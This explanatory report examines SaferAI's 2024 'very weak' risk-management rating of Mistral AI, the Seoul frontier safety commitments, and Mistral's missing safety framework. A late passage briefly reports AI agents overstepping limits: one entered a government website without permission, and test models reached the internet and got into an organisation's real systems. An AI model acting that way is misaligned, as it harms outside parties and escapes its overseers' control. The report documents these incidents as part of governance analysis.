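# SaferAI's October 2024 rating of Mistral AI's risk management

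## What Mistral promised at the Seoul summit

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Mistral AI, a French developer of AI models, promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. That October, the French nonprofit SaferAI rated how six AI companies manage risk and labelled Mistral "very weak". Mistral still had no framework in December 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of such documents. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave it an F for safety frameworks.

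A safety framework is a company's published account of how it will find, measure and limit severe risks from its most capable models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023. SaferAI's rating, which TIME reported in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* (Chow, 2024), covered more than safety frameworks. But the rating and the Seoul promise both bear on whether outsiders can find out what a company would do if one of its models turned out to be dangerous.

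### Mistral in 2024

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023, with Mensch as chief executive. All three came from research jobs at Google DeepMind and Meta, and within two months they had raised €105 million, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Mistral AI*. Their first model, Mistral 7B, came out that September with open weights, meaning that anyone could download, run and modify its trained parameters. Openness was a large part of why they founded the company. Mistral says that the big technology companies were closing off in 2022, and that the founders wanted a European company that would return control to users.

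Mistral Large followed in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit. In June, just after the summit, investors invested another €600 million at a valuation of about €5.8 billion. The company was still small. It hired its 100th employee on 30 September 2024, two days before SaferAI published its ratings, and most of the companies that signed the same promise in Seoul were far larger.

### The text of the commitments

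South Korea and the United Kingdom jointly hosted the AI Seoul Summit, held largely online on 21 and 22 May 2024, six months after the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. On the opening day, the two governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments). Mistral signed alongside Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as smaller developers such as Cohere in Canada and Zhipu in China. Thirteen of the 16 supplied a statement for the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Mistral, Naver and Samsung did not, though this proves little. Four more companies joined later. Officials last updated the UK government's page for the commitments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025, when they added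 new names.

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the commitments in full. In the opening paragraph, the companies make their central promise: to develop and deploy their frontier models responsibly, and to demonstrate this by "publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in France. Eight numbered paragraphs then set out what the companies will do and, by extension, what a framework should cover.

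Under Paragraph I, a company will assess the risks of a frontier model across its whole life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment should consider what the model can do, the setting in which people will use it, how well the safeguards work and, where appropriate, the results of outside evaluators.

Paragraph II introduces the risk threshold, the level at which a severe risk counts as intolerable unless the company reduces it. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government, in Mistral's case France's. The company also explains how it chose them, gives specific examples of intolerable situations, and monitors how close its models are to crossing them. A threshold can be based on a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards or the context of use, as long as it is possible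 to tell whether a model has crossed it. The text doesn't define "severe", so the company largely decides that too.

Under paragraph III, the company describes how it will keep risks below the thresholds, for example by changing how a model behaves or protecting unreleased weights from theft. If this fails, paragraph IV says the company will continue to develop or deploy a model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. In the extreme, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

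The word "unreleased" in paragraph III matters for an open-weight developer. The commitments do not prohibit signatories from publishing their weights, and Meta and the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi, which both release open models, also signed. A company can withdraw a model it offers only through its own servers, but it cannot recall copies of weights it has published. Any safeguard it adds after publication reaches only people who choose to install it or who use the company's own service. Mistral therefore has to rely almost entirely on the check before release.

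The remaining paragraphs commit companies to keep investing in their ability to carry out the earlier commitments (V), assign roles and resources internally (VI), be publicly transparent about how they are carrying out the commitments (VII), and explain how outsiders, "if at all", take part in judging the risks and the company's adherence to its own framework (VIII). The signatories also affirmed existing good practices, including internal and external red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model fail or misbehave), cybersecurity, and public reporting of what models can and cannot do. Following these practices does not fulfil the separate commitment to produce a framework.

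The one exception to public disclosure, in paragraph VII, allows a company to withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The company should still share the details with trusted actors such as its home government, as appropriate. A company could reasonably use this exception to keep the specifics of a biological weapons test out of its framework. It is a weak justification for having no framework, because the promise to publish one is in the opening paragraph, where the exception does not apply.

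The Seoul commitments apply only to "frontier AI", defined as highly capable general-purpose AI that can handle many kinds of task and is at least as good as the most advanced models in existence. On a strict reading, a company whose models trail the best ones has no frontier models and so doesn't need to write a framework. The text includes no benchmark for "most advanced" and no body to decide who qualifies.

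The strict reading still looks weak. A company that thought the commitments did not apply to it would have had little reason to sign them, and the UK government announced that the signatories "will each publish safety frameworks", with no exception for companies behind the leaders. Mistral also describes its mission as making "frontier AI open to all". A company does not need a leading model to write a safety framework, either. METR's *Published company policies* includes a sample framework for what METR calls "pre-frontier" AI.

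Companies may also change their approach as the science develops. If they do, they are to say so in public and give their reasons.

### What a safety framework contains

By December 2025 twelve companies had published a framework, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares all twelve. Every framework includes safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability and a plan for updates. Nine include thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and eight include conditions under which the company would stop developing a model.

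Biological weapons show how the parts of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, fit together. The dangerous capability is helping people make a weapon they could not make alone. One test is an uplift trial, in which people without expertise attempt a relevant task with the model's help and evaluators compare their results with those of people who worked without it. The threshold is the point at which the model can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and deploy such a weapon. If a model reaches that threshold, Anthropic must apply stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the weights, and it commits to hold the model back if those safeguards are not ready. A higher threshold concerns help to state weapons programmes.

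Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has the same basic design but uses the term "Critical Capability Levels" for the points at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without countermeasures. Other companies took different approaches. Cohere's framework, for example, deals mainly with malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, but METR still counts it among the twelve.

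This latitude meant that Mistral had made a promise that a fairly thin document could meet, and several companies published one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) graded the published documents, and the median company scored 16% on identifying risks and 21% on treating them. Even a combination of the best commitments found across the industry would score only 47% and 54%. A thin framework may not make anyone safer, but it does give outsiders a text to hold the company to.

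### The deadline and its legal force

When the signatories made their commitments in May 2024, they had until the AI Action Summit in France to meet them. The British government then expected the summit in "early 2025", and it took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The UK government also arranged a conference in San Francisco for 21 and 22 November 2024, where developers were to give details of their frameworks and exchange ideas with researchers. When SaferAI published its ratings on 2 October 2024, Mistral had more than four months left, so it had not broken its promise, and the rating was not a finding that it had.

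The commitments are voluntary, according to both their text and law firm Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), and there are no penalties or inspectors to enforce them. When a journalist asked the British technology ministry at the time when it would push for mandatory commitments, the ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. There was already some reason to doubt that companies would keep voluntary commitments. Four leading developers had agreed at Bletchley Park to let the British government's AI Safety Institute test their models before release, but Politico reported that by late April 2024 three of them had yet to give it that access.

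Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the commitments in the official press release but added that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, expected them to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. On that view, the only sanction is public embarrassment, which depends on somebody checking. The Paris summit was the obvious occasion for a check, but *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that the summit's programme left out any follow-up with the companies that had promised frameworks.

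### Who had a framework by October 2024

Few signatories had published a detailed framework by the time of the rating. The first edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from August 2024, lists three: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic had published its first version in September 2023 and OpenAI had adopted its own the same year, both before the Seoul summit. A footnote adds the policy of Magic, a start-up that builds coding models and was not among the original 16 signatories. Magic committed not to deploy frontier coding models before testing them for dangerous capabilities, which suggests that a company could write a policy without a staff as large as Google's.

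Naver, the South Korean internet company, had also published an AI Safety Framework in the summer of 2024. The framework is missing from METR's August list but appears in the later ones, where METR finds that it has no capability thresholds.

That leaves 12 of the 16 original signatories without a framework in October 2024, including Mistral, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Of the six companies that SaferAI rated, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks. Meta, Mistral and xAI had none, and they are the three that Chow lists as "very weak".

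## SaferAI's rating and the case behind it

SaferAI published its first ratings on 2 October 2024, just after California's governor vetoed a bill to regulate AI. Siméon Campos, the nonprofit's founder, wanted a clear standard for how AI companies handle risk. He told Chow that the ratings would "fill a hole" while governments were not making such assessments themselves.

SaferAI also presses policymakers in France and elsewhere to promote risk management for general-purpose AI. It designed its grading to be compatible with the EU AI Act and the G7's Hiroshima Process, an international effort to set standards for AI developers. Most of its money comes from Founders Pledge, a nonprofit, and the investor Jaan Tallinn, according to Chow. SaferAI cannot publicly list all its funders, who come from the wider AI safety field, according to a review on Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable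 projects. None of this makes the ratings wrong, but low scores support SaferAI's argument that companies manage risk badly, and it grades companies on disclosure while keeping some of its own funders private.

### What SaferAI measured

SaferAI assessed companies' procedures for red teaming, modeling threats and reducing risks, but did not test any models. TIME corrected its article to make clear that the researchers did no red teaming of their own. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that the researchers relied on what companies had made public, including research papers and the system cards released with their models. That paper is the December 2025 study that graded the published frameworks, and all of its authors, including Campos, did the work at SaferAI.

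SaferAI describes the 2024 method in *Towards quantitative AI risk management*. A company should start by looking for dangers in the existing literature and through open-ended red teaming, which means testing a model without a fixed list of harms. It should turn what it finds into scenarios whose likelihood and severity it can estimate. It should then decide how much risk it will tolerate, work out which capabilities would push the risk past that level, and plan safeguards to keep the risk below it. It should also give evidence that the safeguards would be enough.

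SaferAI considers the choice of risk tolerance the most important part, and wants companies to express it as a number, the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. It illustrates this with an imagined argument about ASL-3, a level of dangerous capability in Anthropic's framework. One person fears an attack that could kill more than a million people. The other puts the chance at about 5% with the planned safeguards, and finds that acceptable because doing nothing seems at least as risky. Multiplying the two figures gives an expected toll of at least 50,000 deaths. The two people disagree partly about the odds and partly about how much risk is acceptable, and a capability threshold on its own hides both disagreements. SaferAI therefore asks companies to state a tolerance first, then use it to pair each capability level with the protection that must be in place when a model reaches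 that level.

SaferAI scored each company from 0 (no risk management) to 5, and counted any score above 4 as strong. It left out internal governance, such as who makes decisions and who can challenge them, because governance affects all the areas it did score and might have been counted twice.

### The results

Anthropic came first with 2.2 out of 5, which SaferAI called "moderate". SaferAI rated OpenAI and Google DeepMind "weak", and Meta, Mistral and xAI "very weak". xAI came last with zero. In July 2025, TIME gave Meta's 2024 score as 14%, equivalent to 0.7 out of 5.

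SaferAI put its full assessments on a separate ratings website. Neither TIME's two articles nor the text of SaferAI's summary includes Mistral's exact score, its marks on each part of the method, or the reasons for them. Since xAI alone ranked last, Mistral presumably scored above zero. Its label puts it below OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Campos said xAI scored zero because it had published hardly anything about risk management. He may have thought much the same of Mistral, but Chow reports the explanation only for xAI.

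Even the companies with frameworks fell well short of SaferAI's high standard. SaferAI faulted Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for having no defined risk tolerance, no quantitative or semi-quantitative risk assessment and no systematic way of identifying risks. No AI company had set a numerical risk tolerance, and the six companies scored lowest on risk tolerance. Some of Mistral's low mark therefore reflects a standard that no company met, so the gap between its score and Anthropic's is more informative than its gap from the maximum of 5.

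### The case for judging what companies publish

SaferAI begins by arguing that when a company announces a threshold without justifying it, outside critics have no reasoning to challenge. Mistral had no framework, so critics did not even have thresholds to judge as too lax.

Campos also points to older hazardous industries such as nuclear power, biosafety and aviation, which he told Chow deal with very different things but manage risk on similar principles. SaferAI's main example is probabilistic risk assessment, in which nuclear engineers estimate how likely a reactor is to fail and how bad the failure would be. The early estimates were poor, but producing them pushed experts to publish their methods, invite outside criticism and refine the numbers with regulators. SaferAI credits this process with a large improvement in reactor safety. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), a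 paper led by Campos, adapts the approach to AI and adds the internal governance that the 2024 ratings had left out.

The comparison has limits. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the older industries learned gradually from accidents, while AI companies have to prepare for capabilities that do not exist yet. SaferAI also concedes that there was little public research on how to translate an AI capability into a probability of harm, and it had only just started its own project on this, beginning with cyberattacks. In 2024, it was therefore asking companies for numbers that nobody knew how to calculate well. That is a good reason to be lenient about the quality of a company's estimates, but a much weaker reason for a company not to publish which dangers it looks for and what it would do if it found one, since neither requires a formula.

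Yoshua Bengio endorsed the ratings, saying of AI companies, "We can't let them grade their own homework." Without a published framework, only Mistral's staff and the people it chooses to tell can judge its pre-release checks. Bengio also hoped the ratings would "guarantee the safety" of companies' models, which is too much to expect from a review of documents.

### Objections to the rating

Mistral could have tested its models carefully without writing about it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that, by judging documents at face value, they may underrate a company with strong internal practices and little documentation. SaferAI suspects that some developers privately estimate risks in numbers but don't publicise this because numbers "seem unserious". It defends its approach by saying that it grades practices companies ought to document in public, and that without independent audits, outsiders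 can't tell a careful company that publishes little from a careless one. If so, "very weak" fairly describes what Mistral had shown the public, but doesn't establish what its engineers did.

Mistral is secretive about other things too, which makes its silence on safety harder to interpret. In December 2025, Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models gave the company zero for disclosing how it acquires training data. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* quotes Mistral's help pages: "We do not communicate on our training datasets." Mistral also keeps the details of its training process private. It might run safety tests without disclosing them, so its silence is weaker evidence of neglect than a more open company's would be. But that silence gives outsiders no grounds for confidence either. Mistral was also one of four companies that did not respond when the Future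 of Life Institute surveyed nine for its 2026 index, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

Mistral's small size may also have lowered its rating. Stelling and colleagues now assess only safety frameworks, partly because companies publish very different numbers of documents, which could favour larger companies. The 2024 ratings did not have this safeguard.

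The Seoul deadline was still four months away, though this doesn't affect whether SaferAI described October 2024 accurately. Campos treated the scores as provisional. He hoped xAI's zero was "transitory" and that the company would publish something within six months so SaferAI could update its grade.

A more basic objection is that a company's paperwork is a poor guide to how its models behave. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, tests chat models with prompts about hazards such as child sexual exploitation, hate and indiscriminate weapons, and grades the responses from "Poor" to "Excellent". MLCommons' *Mistralai Mistral Large 2402* rates Mistral's February 2024 model "Very Good" overall, the second-highest grade. MLCommons' *Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation (Recipe)* gives a later Mistral model the same grade on the French-language version of the test.

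These are respectable results for models of that period, and they count against reading "very weak" to mean that Mistral's chatbot was unusually dangerous. But MLCommons measured how finished models responded to a set of prompts, while SaferAI asked how a company would discover that its next model could help someone build a weapon, and whether it would then hold the model back. The French result also depended on output moderation, a filter on the model's answers that someone running an open-weight model on their own computers can leave out.

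SaferAI's independence later came into question because it graded G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, after helping to write the company's safety framework. This is close to the problem that Bengio described. G42 came third of 12 with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind, and received 90% for its commitment to annual external audits. Stelling and colleagues disclose the connection and publish the quotations and reasoning behind every score, so readers can check whether they favoured G42. The conflict doesn't directly affect Mistral's 2024 label, because G42 was not among the six companies in that round.

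Rankings of this kind also depend heavily on what the raters count, so a gap of a few points in SaferAI's scores means little. Stelling and colleagues put Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%, while AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, has Google DeepMind at 20% and Meta at 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the differences to their narrow focus on written commitments. Google DeepMind complained to TIME in July 2025 that SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute had not taken all its safety work into account.

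### What publishing a framework earns

SaferAI rated the industry again in July 2025, using a more detailed method that Stelling and colleagues later set out in full. The method has 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% if it meets the criterion to the highest standard. For example, one criterion is whether the company has defined the most risk it will accept, perhaps as a number of deaths for biological weapons or as economic damage for cyberattacks. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). Two researchers gave the initial scores and two others reviewed them.

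Five of the six companies from 2024 had frameworks to grade by then.

| Company | October 2024 | July 2025 | Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Moderate (2.2 out of 5, or 44%) | 35% | 34% |
| OpenAI | Weak | 33% | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | Weak | 20% | 20% |
| Meta | Very weak (14%) | 22% | 21% |
| xAI | Very weak (0%) | 18% | 16% |
| Mistral | Very weak | No framework | No framework |

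Meta and xAI are the closest comparisons for Mistral, since both shared its label in 2024 and then published a framework. Meta's score rose by 8 percentage points and xAI's by 18. Some of the change between rounds came from the new method, so these increases don't isolate the effect of publishing a framework. Both scores were still low. "It was a big step for many of these companies to write their plans," Campos said in Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), but added that many plans were still far from what experts consider adequate.

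Stelling and colleagues gave the 12 frameworks scores from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Nine companies scored zero on looking for unknown kinds of risk. None reached 25% on defining a risk tolerance that outsiders could verify, and most used phrases such as "as appropriate" to describe when they would pause development. Stelling and colleagues call their criteria aspirational, so the median does not mean that a typical company does only 18% of what it reasonably could. But a company that adopted the best existing commitment among the 12 on each criterion would score 54%, which suggests that unattainable criteria do not fully explain the low scores.

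Even a good framework doesn't guarantee that a company will keep its commitments. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. Critics could point out the failure because xAI had put the commitment in writing.

Stelling and colleagues name Mistral as one of six companies that had not published the framework they promised, so it has no percentage score. Cohere published a thin framework and came last, so a reader who looks only at the scores could easily conclude that it had done worse than Mistral. Scoring only published frameworks therefore gives companies an incentive to withhold weak ones.

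Smaller companies could compete with the leaders on parts of the test. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta. Naver, for instance, matches OpenAI's 90% for board oversight. Companies also have the most room to improve in governance, where the median score is 20% and the best commitments combined would score 75%. They could borrow many of the practices from banking, aviation and nuclear power. Stelling and colleagues suggest that some smaller companies may score highly because developers whose models trail the leaders may face less pressure to carry out ambitious promises, and so find them easier to publish.

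## Mistral's position on safety frameworks

Mistral appears never to have replied publicly to SaferAI's rating. Chow's article includes no comment from the company, and none of the posts listed on Mistral's blog up to 24 August 2026 mentions the rating in its title. A spokesperson may have answered a reporter elsewhere.

Mistral has said almost as little about safety frameworks. It promised one in Seoul and has apparently never explained why it missed the deadline. Mensch has talked a great deal about AI risk and regulation. Arguments for doing without a framework can be inferred from his remarks, but he does not seem to have offered any of them as Mistral's reason for not publishing one.

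### Regulating uses before models

In November 2023, EU negotiators were deciding whether the AI Act should impose duties on the developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. Mensch objected in a statement reproduced by the software blogger Willison (2023). He called a foundation model an "engine" and said that nobody could regulate an engine apart from its use. He argued that people write malware in the programming language C, but governments ban the malware and strengthen networks instead of regulating C. He saw nothing in the models' behaviour that justified treating them differently.

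Two days later, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper with much the same reasoning. It located the risks in applications "rather than in the technology itself" and proposed a code of conduct for foundation models, initially without sanctions, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. Fortune (2023) reported that the paper threw the talks into disarray. Mistral and the French government held similar views, though the timing doesn't show who persuaded whom.

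Mensch has also described this as a "product safety" approach, in a podcast interview summarised by TubeGraph. Regulators would press the companies that make applications, and those companies would pass the pressure on to model developers through their demands. This is a sensible way to handle many harms. A company that sells software to hospitals can test a model on medical tasks, and will change supplier if the model invents doses. The think tank Bruegel gave Mensch's side some independent support in *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, warning that imposing every obligation on every developer, large or small, could entrench OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

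The pressure is much weaker for the severe risks that safety frameworks address. A hospital has no reason to check whether its model could help someone make a pathogen, and a person who downloads the weights for that purpose won't object if the model helps. The comparison with C has also become less convincing, partly by Mensch's own account, because models can now do hacking work that a programming language doesn't do for its user. In 2026, he told a French commission of inquiry that modern models can orchestrate attacks, detect vulnerabilities and suggest exploits. He added that Mistral's models could find the same vulnerabilities as Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its hacking ability, according to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France against letting Anthropic's Mythos scan military*.

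Even if Mensch was right about the law, his argument gives Mistral no reason to withhold a framework. The three governments wanted developers to regulate themselves, and publishing a framework is one way to do that. Their critics thought self-regulation would fail. Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* (2023) called the lack of mandatory rules "a gross mistake". A company that hoped to prove those critics wrong had a strong incentive to keep its voluntary promises.

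The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 with duties for general-purpose models, and Mistral has since campaigned to simplify the rules. In its April 2026 playbook for European AI, Mistral complains of overlap between seven EU laws and asks for common templates, a single reporting portal, and exemptions for companies that already meet an equivalent requirement under another law. It also asks the EU to define more clearly the thresholds at which a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk. Finally, it wants no new rule to apply until the relevant standards and guidelines are available, so late guidance would delay the rule.

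Mistral says that these changes would reduce compliance work without sacrificing the goals of the rules. A company trying to follow seven laws at once has a fair complaint, but it applies to documents that governments require in a set form. The Seoul commitments let Mistral choose the form, length and even thresholds of its framework.

### Safety in the deployed system

Five weeks after SaferAI published its rating, Mistral released a tool for filtering a model's inputs and outputs. The company wrote in *Mistral Moderation API* (2024) that it considers "system level guardrails" critical to protecting the products its customers build. The tool is a language model trained to sort text into nine categories of undesirable content, including personal information and unqualified advice. One version classifies raw text, and the other uses the earlier messages in a conversation to classify the latest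 one, since whether words are harmful can depend on context. Mistral already used the tool in its chatbot, Le Chat, and invited customers to adapt it to their own standards. In August 2026, it added Shieldstral, an open-weight safety classifier that handles more than text.

A good argument for these products is that a bank and a children's game need different filters, and the developer of a general-purpose model cannot choose one setting that suits both. A customer who knows the users can often decide better than the developer what the system should block.

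But a filter doesn't help at the stage SaferAI was asking about, when a company finds out what a new model can do and decides whether to release it.

Mistral accepts some responsibility for safety during development. On a page about child abuse prevention, it endorses "safety by design" and commits to preventive principles in how it develops, deploys and maintains its models. So the company does not object in principle to public commitments about development. A safety framework would contain similar commitments about biological weapons and cyberattacks, with thresholds and tests.

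### Open weights and the reply to AFP

Mistral has tried to position itself as the most open of the companies that release open weights, according to Fortune (2025). Mensch's main argument for openness concerns who controls AI. Business Today's *AI Will Change How The Economy Is Run* (2026) reports that at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he warned against concentrating AI in a few corporations and said that countries must own and control their AI systems. In an essay that October, he argued that the owner of a closed model decides its price, which uses to allow and which versions stay available.

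In June 2026, the US government blocked Anthropic from offering Mythos to foreigners on national security grounds, and lifted the ban only at the end of the month. The Next Web reported that Mensch thanked Anthropic and the US government for showing why Mistral was in "such an interesting position". The ban helped his case for open models, because a European company that has downloaded a model's weights can keep running them whatever the US government decides. Mensch also has an obvious commercial interest in making this argument, and Stan noted in *Mistral CEO* (2026) that Mensch's advice to businesses to choose open models "ends at Mistral's door".

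Open weights also make a model easier to study. Outside researchers can run as many tests as they like and examine its internal workings without asking the developer for access. Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 3 under a permissive licence in December 2025, but the European Open Source AI Index (2026) found no training code, datasheet or research paper. Researchers can therefore learn a lot about what the model does, but much less about how Mistral made it. They also can't begin until the weights are out, which is too late to advise against the release.

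Mistral came closest to defending its record in July 2026, after it placed last of nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's safety index. It told the news agency AFP that the index's framework was not suited to its approach to developing AI models, according to eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*. Mistral was referring to the institute's grading scheme, not to safety frameworks of the kind it had promised. AFP added that Mistral develops open models, while many of its competitors develop closed ones.

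Mistral could have a reasonable point. A company that runs its model only on its own servers can watch for misuse and ban users, but an open-weight developer can't do this when people run copies elsewhere. An index that rewarded such controls would penalise openness. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, so Mistral may not have expected a sympathetic hearing.

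The rankings don't support this explanation for Mistral's last place. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, three Chinese companies that also release open models, all placed higher. DeepSeek and Alibaba had also ignored the institute's survey, so Mistral's failure to respond can't fully explain its position either. Mistral could have used the survey to say which questions did not suit an open-weight developer. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told AFP that the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times".

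Developers that release open weights can still write safety frameworks, as Meta and NVIDIA have done. If anything, they need a framework more than other developers do, because they cannot recall their models. Other people can also remove a model's safeguards, for example by training it further until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Mistral would therefore need to test what a model can do without safeguards before publishing its weights.

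A framework would also have to name the capabilities that would stop Mistral from publishing a model's weights. Mistral has withheld weights before. It drew criticism in 2024 for releasing several closed models through Microsoft's cloud service, so it already decides model by model which to open.

Mistral might reply that its models trail the best ones, so releasing them gives malicious users little they could not get elsewhere. Mensch conceded in June 2026 that "we do not yet own the best language models". That lag could be a good reason to release a particular model, but someone has to check that the model trails in dangerous capabilities as well as useful ones. A framework would commit Mistral to making that comparison and explaining its method.

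The defence will also not hold for long if Mensch is right about Mistral's progress. On 8 October 2026, two days after Mistral launched its Large 4 model, he said that the company was "a few months" from catching up with the American AI giants, according to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026). He said that Mistral had trained Large 4 with much more computing power and that the model could work for hours at a time.

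### Extreme risk and rivals' interests

Mensch was sceptical about extreme risk before the Seoul summit. In April 2024, a month earlier, he called the technology industry's fascination with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking, "very religious". "I'm a strong atheist," he said. "So I don't believe in AGI." Hogg (2024) reported the remarks in *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger says tech CEOs' obsession with AI*. Someone can doubt AGI and still sign the Seoul commitments, because a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon without matching people at everything else.

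In February 2026, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told Le Monde and France Inter that warnings about the extreme risks of AI were "mostly distraction tactics", according to *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just published an essay on the dangers of advanced AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had proposed an international body to coordinate on it. Mensch called scenarios in which AI wipes out humanity "still science fiction". He said the real danger in the near future was that AI would influence how people think and vote, and that the companies warning of extreme risks were the ones that controlled the tools for doing it.

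Mass political manipulation is a serious risk, and Mensch could have centred a safety framework on it. His disagreement with Altman and Amodei was a reason to write a different framework from theirs. The Seoul text doesn't define "severe", so Mistral was free to set a threshold for a model's power to persuade voters, test models against it and say what it would do if one crossed it.

In June 2026, as OpenAI and Anthropic called for regulation, Mensch said their "fear marketing" was meant to stop competitors from catching up and to "solidify monopolies" (franceinfo, *Solidifier des monopoles*, 2026). He has a point about incentives, since large companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones, a concern Bruegel also raised in 2023. But the warnings could be true even if the companies profit from them, and Mistral has its own commercial reasons to play down risks that might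 lead governments to restrict open weights.

Mistral's tone changed somewhat in September 2026, as calls to slow down and regulate AI grew in the United States. In a statement to AFP, the company again accused some companies of promoting rules designed to favour them over competitors. But it also acknowledged that models become "powerful actors" when people give them tools and freedom to act, and that careless use of AI agents had already had serious consequences. It said safe deployment requires suitable computing infrastructure, oversight and strict separation of access rights. Estado de Minas' *Empresa de IA Mistral critica atores que buscam 'fortalecer sua posição'* (2026) carried the statement on 15 September, the day OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind announced they were working on a body to oversee AI risks.

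Mensch made his sharpest accusation two weeks later, telling CNBC on 29 September that the American debate "has been a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". Constantin (2026) gives the background in *A cover for the negligence*. The day before Mensch's remark, OpenAI had cancelled the release of a model because it did not meet the company's safety standards. Earlier in September, one of OpenAI's agents had entered an Australian government website without permission, and Amodei had urged developers to improve their models more slowly. In July, Anthropic had disclosed three cases in which its models reached the internet during a test and got into an organisation's real systems.

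These incidents lend some support to the charge of negligence. Mensch may still have thought of extinction as science fiction, but he no longer treated the dangers of advanced models as mainly a story told by rivals. He accepted that agents could break into other people's computers. He said that agents with many tools "can go and do things that you do not expect", and that companies need systems to contain them.

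Mensch said Mistral gives its business customers systems for monitoring their agents. The company had no plans to slow development of its advanced models and planned to increase its computing capacity sixfold within a year. He expected the next generation of models to close much of the gap with the American leaders. In his October essay, he called it "a fundamental mistake" for Europe to leave the most advanced models to the United States and China (Constantin, 2026, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*). Monitoring will help the customers who use it, but Anthropic's three cases happened during testing, before any customer's monitoring could have caught them. A safety framework would have to explain how Mistral contains its own models during testing.

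## Whether Mistral has published a safety framework since

Mistral had not published a safety framework by 3 June 2026, the date of the latest direct check. No reliable sign of one appeared between then and early December 2026, but the evidence for those six months is indirect, and Mistral could have posted a document on its legal pages without announcing it.

### From the deadline to June 2026

Nine days after the Seoul deadline passed, The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors technology companies, published a tracker of the 16 original signatories. The project found that ten of them, including Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled all of the commitments. Six companies received an F, and Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-. This doesn't prove that Mistral had published nothing, because the ten also include Meta, which had released a framework a week before the deadline but,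 in the project's view, left part of the promise unmet.

METR's list is better evidence because it records whether a document exists. In December 2025, METR named six of the 20 signatories that had not yet published a framework: Mistral (the only European signatory), 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. It separately noted partial efforts by IBM, which had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR would probably have mentioned a partial effort by Mistral too.

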